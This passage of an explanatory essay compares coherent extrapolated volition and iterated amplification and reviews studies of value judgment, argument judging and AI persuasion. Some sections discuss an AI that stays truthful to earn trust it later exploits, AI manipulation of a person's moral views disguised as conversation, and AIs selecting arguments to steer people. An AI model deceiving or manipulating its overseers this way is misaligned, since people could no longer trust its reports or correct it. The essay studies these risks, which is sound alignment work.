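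Yudkowsky's own suggestion is more limited. The programmers might appoint a *Last Judge*, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome of the initial dynamic and either let the AI proceed or stop it. The Judge can't ask for a different outcome. In his terms, the programmers may have an off switch but not a steering wheel, because someone who kept adjusting the procedure until they liked the result would in effect be taking over the world.

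Each new try gives a person more influence over the future, because someone who can choose among n proposed outcomes has up to log₂(n) bits of control. Yudkowsky was willing to allow the programmers at least three tries (about 1.6 bits) but thought they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen (4 bits). He wasn't sure that a Last Judge would be necessary. He expected a better theory of AI to specify how to verify the outcome, following the general rule that people shouldn't trust a procedure until they have seen it work better than they do.

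The Judge's verdict is crude because it can only approve or reject a future as a whole. In Yudkowsky's example, the Judge sees a world that lets infants follow their own extrapolated wishes, which lead them away from becoming human. Their parents weep, and philosophers offer wise-sounding justifications. The Judge has to decide whether this is a reason to shut down the AI and lose everything good in that future. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this outcome, but he says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all of them right.

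A tolerant Judge doesn't solve the problem of drift either. The table shows the result of each rule in both versions of the model, assuming the Judge accepts a move of up to 0.5.

| Who has to approve | Where the process ends | Fred and the AI | The society that accepts slavery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stage just before | 1 | The AI runs his life | Slavery is a crime |
| The stage just before and the first stage | 0.2 | The AI does a few things for him | Little changes |
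| The stage just before, then a Last Judge who sees only the final result | 0, because the Judge rejects the whole outcome | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

If someone explains all twenty steps to the Judge and the Judge comes to accept each one, the Judge has gone through the same process as the stages and no longer provides an independent check. Without an explanation, though, the Judge may reject a great improvement because it looks strange. It would help for the Judge to hear the best case against each step from someone other than the AI that proposed it.

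The first stage could instead have a veto over *how* people change. Fred can't foresee which of his opinions will change, but he may already object to lies, threats, drugs, and proposals from an AI that increase its own power. A veto on these would stop the steps that give the AI control of his life, while still letting people persuade one another that slavery is wrong. People with very different values may also find it easier to agree on fair methods than on outcomes. However, people's standards for methods can be wrong too. Many Americans in 1800 thought it fair to decide about slavery without giving the enslaved a vote, so a veto based on their idea of a fair method might also have protected slavery.

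### The same person at every step

In amplification, the human, H, applies a standard of improvement whenever a reply persuades H or fails to, so nobody has to write the standard down. The rounds of training also differ from the stages of a chain of delegates, because only the assistant changes between rounds, and the person who answers in the twentieth round is supposed to have the same standards as in the first.

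This gives amplification something like a first-stage veto at every step. Suppose H's own view on some question is at 0, and H rejects any reply more than 0.2 away from it. H won't approve an answer of 1, however many rounds the training takes. As before, the limit blocks good arguments as well as manipulation.

The protection depends on what H compares the replies with. If H starts from the assistant's latest answer and is willing to go 0.05 further, the model learns the new answer, H starts from there in the next round, and the drift returns. Real people may also change over months of working with an assistant. Designers could check for this by occasionally asking the same questions of people who have never used the assistant and comparing their answers with H's.

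### Asking people which changes are improvements

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, to judge whether particular changes in a person's values made that person wiser. Each participant considered how ChatGPT should respond to one of three users: a Christian girl thinking about an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of January 6 used.

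The process had four main steps:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed participants about what they pay attention to when they make such choices. If they answered with a slogan, it asked about their own experience or about people they admired.
2. It summarized the result on a "values card", which participants could edit.
3. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these and said whether the person had become wiser.
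4. If a majority agreed, a link between the two values went into a *moral graph*, along with the context in which it applied.

Klingefjord and colleagues define a new value as wiser than an old one if a person who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in a given context, perhaps because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. Participants agreed, for example, that someone who wants to motivate a child becomes wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. Both are ways to reach something like a sense of achievement, and igniting curiosity is more effective. Participants did not agree on how to rank igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, which are important in different ways. With this approach, people can judge one change at a time without a final standard of wisdom.

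The study produced 85 values and 100 links. When participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% agreed that theirs was placed fairly. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues also found some evidence that the graph reflected relevant experience. The value most often expressed by participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion rose toward the top of the ranking as more people's judgments came in, although nobody had designated these participants as experts. This is weak evidence because it concerns one value in one of the three scenarios.

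These results show that people can make such judgments and mostly accept others' judgments of their values. They are weaker evidence that the changes were improvements. GPT-4 had instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants were judging a favorable account of it. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A good test would have the model write equally convincing stories about the reverse changes. If participants also approved of a parent who moved from curiosity to discipline, their approval would reflect the quality of the stories more than the values.

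The graph contained only one small cycle, a case in which following the links toward wiser values leads back to the start. This is limited evidence of consistency, because the graph links at most 100 of the 3,570 possible pairs among its 85 values, leaving few places for a cycle to appear.

Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values with PageRank, which was developed for ranking web pages and lets judgments build on one another. If some participants judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the votes for A also help D. This is a form of stepwise endorsement with different people at each step, so it could drift as Fred did. The researchers say transitivity seems to hold for at least one step and needs more research. To test for drift, they could show people a value several links away from their own and ask whether it is still an improvement.

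The way Klingefjord and colleagues define values also affects the results. One participant wrote that an abortion would be murder, and the interview led her to a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for fellow Christians, because encouraging people to follow other religions would violate her own. The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview, and the card as shown does not include her condition. The researchers treat many such conflicts as illusory because, in their view, ideological positions are not really values. That may be a wise way to find common ground, but the standard comes from the designers, whereas the participant insisted on her condition in all three of her replies about the card.

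They hope the method will extend to superintelligent AI, which could propose new values and links for people to check. The AI would then choose the direction of each step and write the argument for it, and people would only approve. This arrangement is the most likely to produce drift. It would be safer if people could also propose links and a separate system argued against the AI's proposals.

AI models have already helped write the standards that developers set for them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its AI model, Claude, and lists several Claude models among the contributors. A suggestion from an earlier model can be useful if people judge it on its merits. But Anthropic also trains Claude to understand and reflect the document, so a trained model's approval is weak evidence that the document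 is good, since similar training might have led it to approve of a different one.

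## Whether small steps can correct present errors

In amplification, H's approval has much the same limit as a trained model's approval of the document it learned from. If H holds a mistaken view and would defend it, H accepts replies that fit the view and rejects the others, and the model learns to do the same. Every copy of H shares the mistake, so adding more copies or more rounds of training may not correct it.

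CEV removes the mistake by definition, but the definition doesn't say how to compute what an improved Fred would want. The AI can observe only the actual Fred, and it has to decide which of his judgments are errors. Suppose he says that an hour of a low-paid rider's time is worth $8, and write

stated value = real value + error

The $8 is equally consistent with Fred valuing the hour at $8 and making no error, and with him valuing it at $14 and erring by −$6. This is why Christiano and colleagues call a model of what people would prefer without their limitations "not identifiable." Asking Fred about more riders won't help if he makes the same error about all of them.

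### Three kinds of error in one tree

The transit question has three levels: which design is better, what an hour of riders' time is worth, and whether a low-paid rider's hour should count for less. How well amplification handles an error in this tree depends on the kind of error.

At the lowest level, a tired copy of H might misread the question and answer yes instead of no, which would tip the city toward the wrong design. Voting is a good remedy for random slips like this. If five copies answer separately, each is right 80% of the time, and their slips are unrelated, the chance that at least three are right is

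10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Suppose H has always driven to work and believes that people who take the bus are seldom in a hurry. Every copy believes this too. If all five copies are right about the same 80% of questions and wrong about the same 20%, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than a single copy. They also agree on every question, so a designer can't use their agreement to tell which answers are right.

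Real judges usually fall somewhere in between. The table includes a mixed case in which five judges share an error on 10% of questions and sometimes err independently on the rest, so each is still right 80% of the time. The last column assumes that the final answer is right only if all three levels are right, and that errors at different levels are unrelated.

| Who answers each question | One question right | All three levels right |
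|---|---|---|
| One copy | 80% | 51% |
| Five copies with independent slips | 94% | 84% |
| Five judges in the mixed case | 89% | 70% |
| Five copies with the same errors | 80% | 51% |

In the mixed case, even a thousand judges could not get more than 90% of single questions right.

A tree can sometimes correct a shared bias by exposing a conflict with H's other beliefs. A copy at the second level might ask what happens to a cleaner whose bus is late, and learn that she could lose her job. That conflicts with the belief that bus riders are seldom in a hurry, so H has a reason to reconsider. But this works only if a copy asks about the cleaner, and a bias that conflicts with none of H's other beliefs will survive. Designers can also replace the copies with different people, who share fewer biases, though this does little about an error common to their whole society.

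H may also lack an idea that the question requires. For example, the faster line might attract so many new riders that people would have to let two full trains pass before boarding. If H has never thought of this, the copies will calculate the hours saved from today's ridership, and their arithmetic will be correct. Voting can't help, because nobody has asked about crowding. An assistant that has read about other cities might mention crowding if asked a general question, such as what comparisons of transit lines usually leave out. But such a question won't produce an idea that nobody has had yet, and a new moral problem may require one.

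An AI following CEV could add the idea of crowding to its model of Fred if the AI had the idea itself. It would then have to predict how Fred would react to something he has never considered. For crowded trains, it could tell the real Fred about the crowding and ask him what he thinks.

### Whether insight breaks into small parts

Yudkowsky wrote down his objections to amplification in March 2018, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published them with Christiano's replies. One objection concerns ideas that nobody in the tree has at the start. Yudkowsky imagines copies of a smart person who knows only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stops existing when the day ends. He asks how such people could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses curvature information without writing out the full table of second derivatives. He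 chose this example because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. Acceleration gives most people a rough idea of a second derivative, but he doubts that any comparison could explain the whole method to someone who doesn't really understand calculus.

He expects that the copies would either fail or end up following written rules that run a smarter program none of them understands. In the second case, the system might invent the optimization method, but the copies' good intentions wouldn't affect how it used that method. He compares the copies to the person in John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese replies by following rules. Just as that person can't make a restaurant order reflect their own taste, a moral person who doesn't understand the optimization method can't tell whether the system is using it for good or evil.

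Christiano replied that he doesn't assume a system made of good parts is good. In his view, systems go wrong because of specific optimization pressures inside them. He would start with weak agents free of these pressures, combine them in a way that adds capability but not the pressures, and repeat. He thought he and Yudkowsky really disagreed about how far people can divide up thinking, and he hoped to settle this by testing simple tasks on which their expectations differed.

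Yudkowsky also describes a neural network that plays Go and finds somewhat better moves the longer it runs, up to some limit. Another network trained to jump ahead to the result of a longer run won't get past that limit, because nothing outside the network shows whether it is winning. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider this a strong objection because he expects humans to converge eventually on good enough answers. If he is right, amplification can correct only the errors H would eventually have found. CEV may correct a few more, because the AI can supply facts that Fred would never have discovered.

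Yudkowsky thought the proposal's best feature was that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as that person. It would also make the same mistakes. He thought exact imitation would require an AI smarter than the person, since it would need all of that person's abilities in addition to its own, and Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on exact imitation. An inexact imitation can add errors that no human made. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with an imitation that was exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent, though he would not trust one that merely seemed human to whoever inspected it.

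Alex Zhu uses the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan to raise the problem of insight in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results and was famous for sudden flashes of insight. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of his claims, so Zhu accepts that step-by-step reasoning can verify such insights, but doubts that it could have produced them.

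In a well-known story, someone asked Ramanujan about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the problem was to find x and n. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction and so on, which solved the problem for streets of every length. He explained that he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem, and then asked himself which one.

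A later comment on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argues that the story exaggerates the mystery. The reasoning divides into three short questions:

1. What equation describes the street? Setting the two totals equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2.
2. Is this a familiar type of equation? It is the same as (2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1, an example of Pell's equation.
3. How do mathematicians solve Pell's equation? They use continued fractions, and the solution in the required range is n = 288 and x = 204.

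The commenter thinks an experienced mathematician could reach the second step within a minute. The commenter also cites Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan filled before going to Cambridge. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. This makes it more plausible that a tree could reproduce Ramanujan's results, but someone in the tree still has to recognize Pell's equation. Copies of a person who had never heard of it would have to discover it first.

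Christiano replies that HCH can benefit from an intuition without reproducing it. If an AI arrives at theorems by intuition, as Ramanujan did, a copy of Hugh can check whether its past claims were true and, if they were, trust the next one because the method works. But he worries about an AI that tells the truth to earn trust it can later exploit. If its claims are true whenever somebody can check them, its record will be as perfect as that of an AI whose claims are always true, so Hugh has to find out how the AI works. Christiano assumes that HCH needs only a modest multiple of the AI's computing budget for this, but a commenter on Zhu's post thinks explaining an opaque algorithm could take vastly more.

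Christiano's answer is also more convincing for mathematics than for values. Hugh can test a mathematical hunch against proofs he already accepts. He could test an assistant with unusual moral insight only by checking whether its earlier judgments matched his own, so an assistant that corrected his bias would fail.

It may be impossible to divide some thinking into small steps. In another discussion, a participant compared long reflection to a calculation that uses a hidden number in the brain and changes it at every step. A person can't read this number by introspection, so they can't write it down for the next copy. Another participant replied that the human in charge can ignore the assistants and decide alone, and so should do at least as well as without them. This reply assumes that the human knows when the assistants are wrong.

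### Experiments on dividing the work

Researchers began to test these ideas on people the same year. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems that combined mathematics and coding. Each person had ten minutes before handing their notes and code to someone new. A person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four.

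The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug in its code was still there at the end. Players had trouble finding it in ten minutes because the problem was large and complicated. The organizers didn't rigorously compare the chains with people working alone, and the players had little practice. One participant remembered making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

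Ought (2020), a research group that had helped with the relay, then tested whether people could *judge* an argument in pieces. One expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. Either way, they built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against each step. Judges saw only one step of the argument. The method accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

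Ought analyzed 2,722 judgments of 49 claims, 25 of them false. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 65% when judges also saw quotations for and against the claim, and to 69% with a layer of smaller claims between the claim and the quotations. The difference between 65% and 69% may be due to chance. Ought also chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the results, and some other rules gave accuracies as low as 55%.

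All three kinds of error appeared in the experiment. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, as people who make random slips would. They also tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average rating above 50%, even in arguments for false claims. Averaging the judges' ratings doesn't remove this bias. The best rule for the deeper trees rejected a step if roughly the most skeptical judge gave it less than a 23% chance of being valid. But Ought could find that rule only because the experts already knew which claims were true, and nobody has known answers to check against in a dispute about fairness.

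The judges were also bad at noticing missing evidence. They overlooked a lack of key evidence for eight of the nine false claims that passed under one rule. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none showed that the reviewer was glad about the *political* message. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could answer only with quotations, and had none showing that evidence was missing. Ought suggested also letting that expert write explanations, which would make it possible to point out gaps the judges hadn't thought to ask about.

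Judges in the 2026 experiments had much stronger help from AI, but the groups that Shi and colleagues studied did worse with it on the questions that Gemini got wrong. Judges who rely on the same assistant can all make the same mistake instead of separate ones. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority about 90% of the time, but if all three copy an assistant that is right 80% of the time, their majority is also right only 80% of the time.

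### When an AI chooses the arguments

An assistant can't correct H's errors without changing H's mind, and it could use the same ability to introduce new errors. Wei Dai gave Christiano an example. An attacker tells an AI to talk with Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps for a very long time, until Christiano believes some moral theory and starts spreading it to his friends. The AI disguises this as an ordinary conversation about philosophy. Christiano's own AI could correct a false statement of fact, but it might be no better than he is at spotting a philosophical mistake.

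Dai considered a filter that learns what he would naturally say and flags messages sent in his name that don't fit. But it would also flag the real Dai if he changed his mind in an unexpected direction. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters let through. If the filters were bad, people might no longer trust each other enough to build better ones together.

Christiano replied that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as composing one. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will push someone toward a conclusion, an equally capable defending AI can predict this too and discount the person's reaction.

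For example, suppose Fred's AI thinks a well-reflected Fred is equally likely to want the road or oppose it. The actual Fred's opinion normally matches the reflected Fred's 80% of the time, so if he opposes the road, the AI is 80% confident that the reflected Fred would too. An attacker then sends a message that makes the actual Fred oppose the road 90% of the time if the reflected Fred would oppose it, and 80% of the time if he wouldn't. If Fred's AI knows this and hears that he opposes the road, its confidence becomes

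(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

The attacker has gained very little, but Fred has lost something, because his AI can no longer learn much from his opinion.

Christiano acknowledged that nobody has a definition of ideal reflection, that an AI that defers to Fred can't simply treat his judgment as evidence, and that an attacker may know things about other people that Fred's AI doesn't. He also described a subtler attack, in which the attacker thinks of several remarks an ordinary person might make and sends the one that pushes Fred hardest in the direction the attacker wants. If ordinary remarks push in either direction equally often, the best of four will push the attacker's way 94% of the time. Fred's AI should become suspicious after ten such remarks in a row. But an honest conversation also leans one way when the better arguments are on one side, so the AI needs some idea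 of how good the arguments are.

Christiano would prefer to put off difficult moral questions until a dangerous period of rapid technological change is over. Until then, people could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted conversations as evidence about what is good. He was more worried about whether people would stop arguing online than about whether communities could recover their trust in each other afterward. Amplification can't put off all such questions, because H makes value judgments even when comparing transit designs.

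His defense also requires an AI as capable as the attacker's. People without one seem to be at a serious disadvantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including laypeople, professional canvassers, world championship debaters, and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament. Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practiced live for hours, and could win £1,000 bonuses.

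In a follow-up, the experts received a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The AI still won. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute its advantage to supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human response speed and message length.

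Designers of amplification could impose the same limits on the assistants' replies, and H already works on one small question at a time. But an AI that is only as persuasive as a coached expert is still very persuasive, and a limit on each reply doesn't limit the combined influence of thousands of replies across a tree. Changing one's mind because of new information is often an improvement, but an assistant could choose true facts that all support the same conclusion, and H would have no reason to reject any of them.

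### Whether a predicted person is safer

An attacker can't send messages to an extrapolated Fred, who exists only in the AI's model. But this Fred has to learn more and think further, and the AI decides which arguments he hears. If sixty arguments favor the road and forty oppose it, the AI could model a Fred who hears only ten, all of them against. It might do this without preferring either outcome, for instance because it searches for the arguments that would change his mind the most. Letting him consider every argument would instead expose him to things like Arbital's hypnotic spirals.

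Yudkowsky warned that a much smarter system trained to win the approval of ordinary people would manipulate them, because they "are not secure systems." An accurate model of Fred would be no harder to manipulate than Fred himself. To protect the model, designers would have to say which influences count as legitimate, which again raises the question of whose standards to use.

The AI does have an advantage, because it can model thousands of Freds, give each a different selection of arguments, and act only on the conclusions they share. That would reveal many cases in which the selection determined the conclusion, but it would miss a bias common to all the selections, for the same reason that five copies of H can all agree and still be wrong.

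With amplification, designers can at least compare two copies of the same person, one who uses AI assistants and one who doesn't. A researcher who proposed this comparison said that if the two disagreed, he would be more inclined to trust the one without assistants, since the assistants might have had a bad influence on the other. But the unaided copy also keeps every error that the assistants could have corrected. To find out whether the assistants corrected or misled the aided copy, someone has to read the replies that changed its mind and judge whether they gave good reasons. This might take an afternoon for one question about bus riders, but reading everything that an extrapolated Fred had studied over a thousand years would take longer than a human lifetime.
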